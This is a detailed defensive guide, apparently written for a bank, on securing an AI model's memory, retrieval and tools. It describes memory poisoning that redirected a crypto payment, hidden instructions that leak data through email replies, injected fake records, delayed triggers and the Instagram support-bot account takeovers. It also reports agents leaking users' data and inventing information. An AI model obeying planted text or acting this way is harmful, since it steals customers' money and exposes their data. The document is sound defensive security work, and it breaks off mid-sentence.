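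They then planted a false memory through Discord, a chat service, by sending the agent an invented history of earlier transfers followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the software saved the whole message. When another user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The memory attack ran on a test network, so the transfer of real money is evidence only for prompt injection. The attack still shows that a memory planted on one platform can redirect a payment requested by someone else on another. These findings describe ElizaOS as it was in 2025, and a firm that builds on a later version should check which users and platforms still share a history.

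Patlan and colleagues also built CrAIBench, a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. The benchmark puts false memories directly into the model's context, so it measures only whether the model acts on them, not whether an attacker could get them saved and recalled. Against the most advanced model they tested, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Warnings in the system prompt and an instruction to ask the user before any transaction helped much less against false memories than against prompt injection.

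Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked better than prompt-based defences. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on about 5,200 examples, some containing false memories. Attack success fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, while prompt-based defences stopped only about 30% of attacks. The model also did slightly better on harmless tasks after fine-tuning. However, the test had only 31 single-step tasks, and the model had trained on the same kind of attack, so the result does not show how it would handle a long conversation or an adaptive attack.

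### Keeping customers' cases apart

The simplest defence is to keep each customer's cases separate. The software stores a customer number with each case, and an authorisation filter lets the search return only the current customer's cases. A fraudster who fills the memory with false cases will then be the only one to see them. This defence doesn't depend on the model or on recognising an attack, but the filter must be correct and every copy of the memory must use it, including caches and summaries.

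Dong and colleagues object that an attacker can get around separation by taking over a victim's account. This is true, but the attack then reaches only one customer, and someone who controls a bank account has more direct ways to steal from it. Separation also doesn't make the planted letter from the landlord case any less dangerous, because A brought it into A's own memory. The main drawback of separation is that the assistant will make the same mistake with A's hotel charge that it made with B's.

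### Having staff approve a case

The bank can recover much of this learning by having an employee approve a case before other customers' conversations can use it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems with related features. MAPLE-Guard rechecks a private memory when it becomes shared. Zep Agent Skills links each saved procedure to the past runs that support it, and withdraws the procedure from search if one of those runs is deleted.

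None of these attack studies measures how well human reviewers would detect poisoned records. Reviewers would have difficulty spotting MINJA's records, because the question is normal and the false step may look like a detail of the bank's systems. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which even advanced AI detectors missed 66% of poisoned memories when they examined each one alone. Reviewers should therefore compare every step with the bank's written policy instead of asking whether the case looks suspicious.

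Repetition can help reviewers choose cases. *Before It Persists* presents SAGE-Mem, a system that keeps new observations as provisional evidence and treats them as lasting beliefs only if they have enough independent support and don't conflict with others. A bank could likewise require the same solution to have worked for several customers. A fraudster with several accounts could fake this, so reviewers also need to know when the accounts were opened and whether they share a device. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das similarly look for coordinated attacks in the metadata of saved memories as well as in the text.

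### Comparing cases with one another

Wei and colleagues automate the check with A-MemGuard, a system that retrieves several memories for a question and has the model reason from each one separately. If one line of reasoning differs too much from the others, the software discards the memory behind it and stores the faulty reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons.

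The paper's headline claim is a cut in attack success of over 95%. In the health-record tests against AgentPoison, this is true of the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. But 6% to 36% of attacks still succeeded from start to finish, depending on the model and search method. Against a MINJA-type attack, success fell from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on harmless health-record questions dropped from 83% to 71% in one set-up but changed little in others.

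The method assumes that most retrieved memories are harmless. Comparing eight memories instead of four cut start-to-finish attack success from 36% to 4% in one test, presumably because harmless ones then formed a clearer majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker creates a majority by flooding the store with false records that agree with one another. *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check whenever there was only one record, since there was nothing to compare it with. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories that are plain facts, such as a phone number, because they contain no line of reasoning to compare.

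At the example bank, the check would work best for common questions, which the approved policies probably answer already. It would work less well for rare questions, such as how to close a dead parent's account from abroad, because a fraudster could easily supply most of the saved cases.

### Tracking what a memory came from

A signature shows who saved a memory but not where its content came from. If the assistant reads a hostile web page and saves its own summary, the summary carries the assistant's valid signature. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also records which earlier memories influenced each new one and how strongly. If a chain of strong links leads back to an outside source, the new memory counts as untrusted, and software outside the model refuses sensitive tool calls that rely on it. The assistant can still use the memory in an answer. This is less disruptive than the approach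 of Das and colleagues, who blocked all sending for the rest of a session.

The weak point is the strength of the links, which has to be estimated, for example by a second language model. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimate for the $K$th step in a chain is

$$w_K=0.9\times 0.7^{K-1}$$

A direct summary scores 0.9. By the fifth summary of a summary, the score falls to 0.22, so software with a threshold of 0.3 would miss the link and trust the result. A lower threshold would catch longer chains but also mark more harmless memories as untrusted.

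MemLineage stopped every attack in a test with scripted attackers. It also stopped all six attacks that had succeeded against a simulated banking assistant without it. But the researchers had deliberately made that assistant vulnerable, and only one of the six attacks worked on the normal version. The researchers left adaptive attacks for later work.

A more serious problem for a shared memory is that the design trusts whatever the user types. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but MINJA's attacker is a user. A bank would have to treat each customer's words as an outside source whenever the assistant uses them in another customer's conversation. Nearly all shared cases would then be untrusted, so the assistant could use them to explain something but not to make a payment.

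### Sampling and voting

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on the attacker's chances of success. The software first rejects any memory without a valid signature, which stopped every attack by an intruder who could write to the database but lacked the signing key. The signature check does not stop a hostile customer, because the assistant signs that customer's cases like everyone else's.

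For such customers, the software retrieves $m$ memories, draws $k$ of them at random, has the model answer from those, and repeats this several times. The answer that wins a majority goes to the customer. If $t$ of the $m$ memories are planted, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With 20 memories, draws of five and one planted memory, this is 0.75. The attacker needs a planted memory in at least three of five draws, each with a probability of 0.25. The chance of that is 10.4%, even if the model always believes the planted memory. The limit quickly becomes useless as the number of planted memories grows:

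| Planted memories | Limit, 20 retrieved | Measured, 20 retrieved | Limit, 11 to 13 retrieved | Measured, 11 to 13 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | – | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | – | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The software has to retrieve about 19 memories for every planted one to keep the limit near 10%. Sharma expects daily quotas and the removal of near-duplicates to keep planted memories few. But MINJA works by planting many similar records, and a fraudster may have several accounts. In a test where an attacker used only ordinary questions, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%, although it had only one planted claim to outvote.

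The vote also relies on a judge model that labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. When Sharma counted identically worded answers instead, attacks succeeded in 14 of 15 cases, because false answers tend to use the same words while harmless ones vary in wording. At a bank, the judge would have to recognise false answers about the bank's own rules, and a judge that could do this would make the vote largely unnecessary. Each question takes ten model calls, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%.

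Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let through 3.8% of attacks with one planted memory, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. This version generates an answer with memory and another without, and uses the one without if they differ. The test questions concerned an invented company's rules, which no model could know without the memory, so the same check would presumably discard many of the genuine rules too.

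### A rule for the example bank

The bank should not let text from one customer's conversation enter another customer's context automatically. The automated defences all need something that a bank can't count on, such as a harmless majority, trustworthy users or a small number of planted records. The bank also has another way to learn from its cases, which works as follows:

1. The software keeps every case in the memory of the customer it came from. It shares only counts, such as how often the assistant failed at each type of request. A fraudster can distort a count but can't put an instruction in it.
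2. When a type of request fails often, an employee reads a sample of cases from customers with no apparent connection to one another.
3. The employee writes a new procedure from the bank's policy, without copying any wording from the cases. It then goes through the same approval as any other policy text.
4. The bank keeps a private list of the cases behind each procedure. If one turns out to be fraudulent, staff withdraw the procedure until someone has checked it again.
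5. The rule against taking payees or investment recommendations from memory applies here too, and it also covers phone numbers and security checks.

This is slower than automatic sharing, and rare problems may never get a procedure. To measure what it loses by not sharing cases, the bank can replay a few hundred old questions on a test system, first with only the approved procedures and then with shared cases added. In B's dispute, the count would show that the assistant often picks the wrong type for hotel charges. An employee could fix that by adding a few lines on which type to choose, and A would get the right steps without the assistant reading B's case.

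## Keeping one customer's data out of another's answers

An approved procedure contains nothing about customer B, so the assistant can safely use it to help customer A. Letters, statements and uploaded files contain private information, but the assistant has to search them to answer customers' questions about their own affairs. If the bank keeps everyone's files in one collection, an ordinary question from A may retrieve B's letter.

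### Why the best match can belong to someone else

Suppose A asks, "when does my fixed mortgage rate end?" The collection includes the four passages below. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Owner | Similarity to A's question | May A see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about the end of B's fixed rate | B | 0.88 | No |
| Letter about the end of A's fixed rate | A | 0.84 | Yes |
| Policy on what happens when a fixed rate ends | The bank, for all customers | 0.77 | Yes |
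| A's home insurance certificate | A | 0.52 | Yes |

B's letter ranks first because its wording is slightly closer to the question. The similarity score depends only on the two texts, not on who is asking. Neither a better embedding model nor keyword search would fix this, since B's letter is a good match for the question.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, give the condition that a secure search has to meet. For a query $q$ from user $u$, it returns from the store $D$ only the passages

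$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \land\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

where $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable relevance and $P$ is the bank's policy on who may see what. With $\theta$ at 0.70, A gets A's own letter and the policy text. B's letter fails the second test and the insurance certificate fails the first. If B types the same question, every score stays the same, but the search returns B's letter and the policy text.

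The authorization filter, the code that applies $P$, has to run before the model reads anything. If the bank instead left B's letter in the context and told the model not to mention other customers, B's privacy would depend on the model following that instruction. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything it receives.

$P$ also has to depend on the individual owner of the data. Many companies grant access by role, such as "accountant" or "manager", but roles can't distinguish between a bank's customers, because A and B have the same one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a shift from roles to finer rules.

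### A test with three departments

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested their own open-source framework, OGX. They created 300 artificial documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal departments. The departments shared one system but were not supposed to see each other's documents. In each set-up, they sent 300 questions that users were entitled to ask and 300 probes in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any forbidden passage.

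Without an authorization filter, 98% to 100% of the probes leaked. With one, none did.

Another 90 probes contained direct prompt injections, such as posing as another user or trying to exploit a debugging mode. Without a filter, 80% of these leaked data in one set-up and 62% in another, lower rates than for the plain questions. The injected text didn't help the attacker because a search engine has no instructions to override, and the extra words probably made the query less similar to the documents. With the filter, none leaked.

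The absence of leaks follows almost directly from the design, since the software withholds any passage that fails the check. The experiment mainly shows that this filter's code worked and that leaving the filter out leads to serious leaks. Zero leaks in 300 attempts can't rule out a rare fault.

The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login server took about 14 of those milliseconds, finding the right store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so customers would not notice the filter.

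In half the set-ups, a program on the user's side called the search and passed the results to the model. In the other half, the server did both, which raised the median response time with the filter on from about 3.4 to 6.4 seconds. Both versions had zero leaks. But the first is safe only if the user's program always runs the filtered search, and a customer can modify the app on their own phone to skip it. The bank therefore has to run the check on its own servers. Arceo and Narsing expect customers to see the first words much sooner if the app displays the answer as the model writes it, which their tests did not do.

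Their guarantee of zero leakage depends on four assumptions, all of which can fail at a bank:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The login system links each session to the right customer | A tablet in a branch keeps the previous customer's session open |
| Every passage gets the correct owner when it enters the store, and the label never changes | An employee scans B's letter into A's file |
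| Nothing reaches the model without passing the check | A programmer adds a feature that puts unfiltered text into the context |
| The database applies the filter it receives | A new version of the database ignores part of the filter |

If someone has filed B's letter under A's name, the filter will follow the label and show the letter to A. The guarantee also doesn't cover dishonest administrators, a compromised server, anything the model learned in training, or attacks that infer data from response times or caches.

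### Filtering during the search or afterwards

The software can apply the filter before or after the search. It can search only the passages that the customer may see, or it can search the whole collection, take the best matches and discard the forbidden ones. Both methods keep B's letter from A, but filtering afterwards may also leave out A's own letter, because forbidden passages can take its place among the best matches.

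Arceo and Narsing measured this on a database that can filter only after searching. Their software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, to allow for those it would discard. Recall is the share of the correct passages that appear in the final five.

| Passages in the store | Recall | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
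| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

The recall figures are exactly 100 divided by the size of the store. Real searches are not this regular, so the numbers probably reflect how the researchers built their artificial data. The underlying problem is real, though. Suppose A owns $n_A$ of the $N$ passages and other customers' letters match the question as well as A's do. If the software fetches $m$ passages, the expected number belonging to A is

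$$m\cdot\frac{n_A}{N}$$

With 25 fetched passages and ten of A's among 50,000, the expected number of A's passages is 0.005, so A would see one of their own about once in 200 questions. The software would have to fetch 25,000 passages to include five of A's on average. A bank's letters come from templates and closely resemble one another, so the bank may be close to this worst case. The assistant would tell A that it can't find the letter, and somebody at the bank might then be tempted to loosen the filter.

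Arceo and Narsing state that filtering during the search keeps recall at 1.000 for stores of any size, but their measurements cover only the database that can't filter this way. Large stores often use an approximate index, which examines a limited number of promising candidates instead of every passage. Some databases apply the filter only to those candidates, which lowers recall again. For customers' own files, a bank can search without an index. Ordinary code can select customer A's ten passages by owner and calculate their similarity scores, which takes almost no time and misses nothing.

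A second check after the search is still worthwhile because it catches cases where the database ignored the filter. OGX uses both the filter and the later check where the database allows it. A bank that has only the later check is less protected. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, concludes that checking access late in the process is far riskier than checking it early.

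The same survey describes ARBITER, which uses an AI model to decide what to let through based on the user's role. Over 389 queries, it scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrongly included and wrongly excluded items. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Even the better score would be unacceptable for bank records, which can be filtered exactly by the owner's customer number.

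Some systems also follow links between records. The software might move from A's rent payment to the landlord's record, and then to the records of the landlord's other tenants. If it checked authorization only for the first record, it would expose all the others. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorization at each step.

### Separate databases, separate indexes or one shared store

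A separate database for each customer protects best against programming mistakes. If a connection reaches only one customer's data, a forgotten filter can't expose anyone else's. The cost rises with the number of customers, so a bank might do this for a few large companies but not for a million households.

Attackers can still get into a separate database with guessed or leaked credentials. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of three departments its own model and database, and two of 35 attempts to get in this way succeeded. A bank with a million databases would also need to keep a million credentials secure. The researchers tested only their own small system, so their results are not an estimate for a bank.

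Customers can share a database but each have a separate search index, which the software chooses using the customer number in the session. In Arceo and Narsing's test on artificial data, separate indexes worked about as well as a shared index with a filter. Both always ranked a correct passage first, while the unfiltered search often didn't. The filter appeared more precise, as 43% of the passages it returned were relevant, compared with 20% for separate indexes. This is probably because it discarded some of the five passages. A search that always returns five passages when only one is relevant can't score above 20%.

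A shared store with a filter is the cheapest option, and its safety depends on where the filter is. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two designs with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. One kept the embeddings and access data in separate tables and combined the results in application code. The other searched and filtered in a single PostgreSQL query. The first design leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries and the second in none. Both leaks came from a simulated bug, so the rate does not show how often real filters fail. The single query was also faster, taking 0.46 milliseconds instead of 1.77 for a search limited by tenant and category. But they did not report recall, so the faster search may have missed some passages.

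They call the single query "correct by construction", but in their example the tenant filter is an ordinary condition that a programmer writes into the query and could leave out of the next one. PostgreSQL's row-level security is stricter because the rule belongs to the table and the database adds it to every query. PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the account that owns the table, so the assistant needs its own restricted account instead of the service account from the simplest build.

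At the example bank, customers' files are already separate from the policies. Those files can go into one database with row-level security, where the software selects them by owner before it compares any text.

### Leaks between users of deployed assistants

The best-documented leak came from a caching fault. A cache is a fast temporary store that saves a program from querying the main database each time. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how ChatGPT users saw other people's data in March 2023:

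1. ChatGPT's server sent requests to the cache over shared connections. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, with responses coming back in the order of the requests.
2. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, that response stayed in the queue.
3. The next request on the same connection, often from an unrelated user, collected the leftover response.
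4. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server treated another user's data as valid.

On 20 March, a server change caused a spike in cancelled requests, and some ChatGPT users then saw the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else. It fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check is an authorization filter, though few people would think to put one on a cache. A filter on document search would not have helped, because no search was involved.

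Causes are less clear in two cases from 2026. In one, developers reported receiving answers to other people's questions during an outage of Anthropic's Claude in June. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”*, relayed users' unconfirmed suspicions that the separation between customers had failed.

In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta staff who were using the company's new agent, Muse. One employee normally discussed fishing weather with it. The agent added the balances of two bank accounts to one of these messages, although he had never discussed banking with it or shared an account. Employees worried that it was mixing up users' conversations. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances too. A bank in this situation would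 need to find out quickly which had happened, and it can do so if it records which data entered the context for each answer. If no tool or search returned those figures, the model made them up.

Stored conversations can also leak. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that a storage area belonging to 302.ai, an AI service, exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody confirmed that criminals had accessed them.

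None of these reports identifies prompt injection as the cause. An ordinary software fault caused the ChatGPT leak and an exposed storage area caused the 302.ai leak, while the other two remain unexplained. Injection is not necessarily the smaller danger, because a victim may never notice a successful injection but would easily notice a stranger's conversation on the screen. Still, testing only for injection would have missed both explained leaks, so a bank also needs ordinary tests, such as running many sessions for two test customers at once, cancelling requests at random, and looking for one customer's data in the other's answers.

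### Ways around the search filter

The transaction tool does not use document search, so filtering the letters does not protect the payments. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, reviewed security problems in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They warn that tools with overly broad access can bring sensitive data into the context or the logs by accident. The bank can give the tool the narrow access that Hardy recommended by leaving the customer number out of the tool's input fields and having the software add it from the login.

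Arceo and Narsing list this problem too, but their experiments measured only leaks through search. Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026) reports what looks like a confused deputy at Meta. Hackers said they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking the company's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses.

A conversation can also contain data that the user no longer has permission to see. If an employee loses access to a client's file at noon, the morning's conversation still contains the file. The software therefore has to check permissions again at each turn and tie each saved conversation to a customer instead of a device.

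Caches can also leak one customer's data to another. To save money, a bank might store answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question. If the cache matches questions only by wording, customer B could ask "What did I spend this month?" and get customer A's total. The software should include the customer number when it looks up a stored answer, or reuse only answers drawn entirely from public texts.

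Attempts to delete cached data can fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built an app that deletes a conversation's data when the session ends, but four of 30 server-side deletions failed because of network errors, a crash and a locked file. The app sent each deletion request only once. If every cache entry expired automatically after a few minutes, its removal would not depend on that request arriving.

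Logs often contain more than the customer saw. If the bank's software records the full context for each answer, A's question about November adds 43 transactions to the log. In the three-department test, two of the 20 log entries visible to one department contained leaked data, even though each department had its own model and database. The sample is tiny, but it shows that separate databases don't prevent leaks through logs. The bank can keep record numbers in the general log and put the full text in a restricted log with a short retention period. Investigators can still reconstruct an answer, but ordinary engineers can't browse customers' finances.

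Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, but a bank may guard them less carefully than that text because they look like meaningless numbers. *Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a review of 72 papers by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, treats leakage from the vector database, which stores the embeddings, as a separate risk. An embedding of 1,000 four-byte numbers takes up 4,000 bytes, which is plenty of room to preserve the wording of a payment reference of at most 140 characters. An attacker can train a model to turn embeddings back into text. For short letters written from a template, guessing may be enough. An attacker with a stolen embedding and the same embedding model can fill in different salaries, compute an embedding for each version of the letter, and see which is closest to the stolen one. Embeddings therefore need the same access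 rules as the original text, and the bank should delete both together.

Fine-tuning a model on customer records is harder to undo, because no filter can remove one customer's data from the model's weights when another customer asks a question. In *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may see every document in its training data. If that data includes a private letter from customer A and another from customer B, no customer may use the model.

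Microsoft researchers designed the rule for companies, where groups of employees often share access to documents. Their method looks for a large set of documents that many people may all read, and Microsoft uses a version of it in its Copilot Tuning product. For a customer-facing assistant, the only documents everyone may read are public ones, so the bank should fine-tune on policies and invented examples.

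Bhatt and colleagues argue that removing names from the records or filtering the model's output is not an adequate substitute for the rule, because a model can paraphrase what it learned and an output filter can't tell which training document a sentence came from. They also reject differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, because it still allows some leakage and makes the model much less useful when applied to whole groups of related records. Their case rests on these arguments and on earlier studies of models repeating training data, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often a fine-tuned assistant would leak.

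Records can also end up in training data even if nobody at the bank decides to train a model. Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reports that a bank employee uploaded customer data to an unauthorized AI app. The bank said it had reached the app's vendor before a model could train on the data.

When call-centre staff use an assistant, a filter that checks only the employee's permissions lets almost everything through, because each employee serves hundreds of customers and may open any of their files. If an employee helps customer A and then customer B in one conversation, A's details are still in the context when the assistant drafts an answer for B. The software can prevent this by tying each conversation to the customer whose case is open and starting a new conversation for the next case.

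Staff assistants can also expose data inside the company. In *Panic Stations*, Landymore relays press reports of an incident at Meta that began when an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. It ended with sensitive user data exposed to employees not authorized to see it. Landymore attributes the incident to a mixture of AI hallucination and miscommunication, so tighter search permissions alone might not have prevented it.

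### Answers that more than one person will see

An authorization filter checks the person asking, but someone else sometimes reads the result. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that a system that retrieves only authorized data may still disclose it improperly.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. He hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the figure to Bob.

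The same trick could work on a bank's customer. Suppose customer A is buying a car and asks the assistant to answer the dealer's email. An instruction hidden in that email could make the assistant propose a viewing on the 9th because A has €9,000 in savings, which would help the dealer negotiate the price. The authorization filter allows this because A may see those savings. An output filter would find only a date, and asking A to approve the draft doesn't help because it looks harmless.

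Their remedy is participant-aware access control, which requires that everyone who will receive the result may see the data behind it. If $R$ is the set of these people, including the person asking, the search returns only

$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \land\ P(r,d)=\text{permit for every } r\in R\}$$

The dealer isn't allowed to see A's savings, so the figure never enters the context and the model can't encode it. The software can still use the emails that A and the dealer have exchanged. This restriction works however cleverly the dealer hides the instruction, but only if the software can identify the recipients. It doesn't apply if A asks for a general summary and then pastes it into an email.

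The rule also blocks many legitimate replies. If a landlord claims that the October rent is missing, A needs to send a record that the landlord may have no right to see. Bhatt and colleagues allow this with explicit consent. At the bank, the app's own code should name the specific record and ask A before the model reads it. A general question such as "use your account data?" would make the attack possible again, and customers who often see such questions will stop reading them.

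The same rule is easier to apply to financial advisers. Suppose an adviser has 200 clients and may see all their files. When the adviser asks for a letter to client A, the recipients are the adviser and A, and the only material both may see is A's file and the bank's general texts. Client B's portfolio therefore stays out of the letter, even though the adviser may read it. For notes that only the adviser will read, the software can require the adviser to choose one client first. For questions about many clients, such as which of them hold a certain fund, an ordinary database query can return a list of names without putting 200 files into the context.

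If A shares a joint account with a partner, both may ask about its transactions, but the partner may not see A's personal account or the notes the assistant has stored in A's memory. A joint mortgage application might state both partners' salaries, so the bank has to decide whether each partner may see the whole document. If the partners use the assistant in a shared conversation, the participant rule limits the assistant to what both may see.

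The owners of a passage can also change, for example when a couple separates and one of them leaves a joint account. If the bank labels each passage with its owners' names, it then has to find and correct every copy, including embeddings and cached answers. It is safer to label each passage with the account number, which doesn't change, and look up the account's current holders whenever someone asks a question. The lookup should also include dates, because the bank may want a former holder to keep access to old statements without seeing new ones.

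## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do with its tools

An authorization filter does not stop planted text from making the assistant create a payment from customer A's own account, because A is entitled to spend that money. The bank should assume that some planted text will hijack the assistant, and work out what an attacker could do with each tool by controlling the assistant's calls to it.

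### How attackers corrupt a tool call

The simplest attack makes the assistant call the wrong tool. For example, a user asks for a spending total, but the assistant creates a payment because it read an instruction an attacker planted. Software outside the model can catch this fairly easily, because nothing in the user's request called for a payment.

A call to the right tool with the wrong arguments is harder to catch. Arguments are the values the model fills in, such as an amount or an account number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this type that contain no instructions. Tools usually return records in a structured format, with symbols such as quotation marks and braces separating the fields. The attacker's text imitates those symbols, so the model mistakes part of it for a separate record from a trusted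 source. Models accept even rough imitations, a mistake ordinary software would not make. Across six models from the second half of 2025, the attack worked in 31% to 43% of tests on records in JSON, a common format.

At the example bank, a fraudster could send A €5 with a reference line that imitates a second transfer of €500. If A then asks the assistant to return the money, it may send back €505. A refund tool that accepts only a transaction number and looks up the amount itself would send back only €5.

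Attackers can also poison a tool's description, which the model reads to learn when to call the tool and what to put in each field. The bank's programmers write the descriptions of its five tools, but if the bank adds a supplier's currency converter, the supplier may write that description, and it gets the same rank as the bank's own rules. A hostile supplier could add a sentence telling the model to include the customer's balance in every request. The sentence could also change how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions with every question. The bank should keep a reviewed copy of each description and refuse to load any description that no longer matches its copy.

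An attacker can extract data through a tool call that looks harmless. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, demonstrated this on ChatGPT 5.2 with invented personal data. A user asked the chatbot to summarise a web page that contained hidden text. The text sent the chatbot to a second page, whose instructions made it open a third address containing the user's birthday. The attacker's server logged all three requests, including the birthday, within five seconds.

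This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate for the whole theft. In a separate test on ChatGPT 5.3, the same style of hidden text redirected the chatbot in 121 of 168 attempts, though the attacker had to guess roughly what the user would ask.

The example bank's assistant can't open web pages, but its message and payment tools can still send data out. The bank can let the message tool write only to its own support staff. The bank's software can leave a payment's reference line blank unless A has typed or approved the text.

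An attacker can also plant an instruction that takes effect later. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested instructions triggered only when the user types something like "thanks". They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an assistant working tools in simulated settings, including a bank. On average, models carried out 16.5% of the delayed instructions and 2.4% of otherwise identical instructions to act immediately. A customer who types "thanks" already has the answer and has probably stopped paying attention. The software should therefore remove the assistant's access to the payment tool as soon as the task that needs it ends.

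### The Instagram takeovers

Attackers don't have to corrupt a tool call if the tool will do what any stranger asks. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through the AI support assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method, based on a video that the hackers posted on Telegram:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home town.
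2. The attacker requested a password reset for the victim's account and chose to chat with the support assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password.

The attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior member of the US Space Force. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta notified at least 20,225 people, and the takeovers began around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May. Some of those people may not have been victims. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that its count for that state was an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners.

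Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames the decision to let a support bot take over an account in one step. Either way, the code that sends the reset link should have looked up the address on file and rejected any other, even one the assistant had accepted in the chat.

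Meta and the attackers both said that accounts with two-factor login were safe. Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links it had sent, and made affected users prove their identity again. A spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites a TechCrunch report that more users lost access the next day and that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

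The same kind of tool would be more dangerous at a bank than at Instagram, because whoever controls the customer's phone number or email address may receive the codes that approve payments, though a bank would probably ask for more proof before resetting a login. The example bank's assistant should have no tool that changes an email address, phone number, password or registered device. If A has a new phone number, the assistant can open the app's own screen for changing it, and that screen can require approval from the device A already uses.

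### Separating planning from reading

Suppose A uploads an invoice for €480 from a firm called Jansen Boilers and types "pay the attached invoice". In the simplest build, one model reads the invoice and decides which tools to call, so text hidden in the invoice can influence that decision. Willison proposed a remedy in 2023, the dual-model pattern, which divides the work between two models:

1. The planning model receives A's request and the list of tools, but not the invoice.
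2. It asks for the invoice. The software stores the text and gives the planning model only a placeholder, such as "document 1".
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the payee, the account number and the amount. The software stores these under placeholders too.
4. The planning model requests a payment with the placeholders as arguments. The software fills in the real values and makes the call.

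An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call anything.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains how it works. The planning model writes its plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. The bank's programmers could write a policy that denies any message containing A's balance unless A is the only recipient.

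Following labels in this way is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses it without fixing the whole plan in advance. In the fullest version of their labels, each value has a set of permitted readers and a set of possible writers. When the software combines two values $x$ and $y$, the result gets

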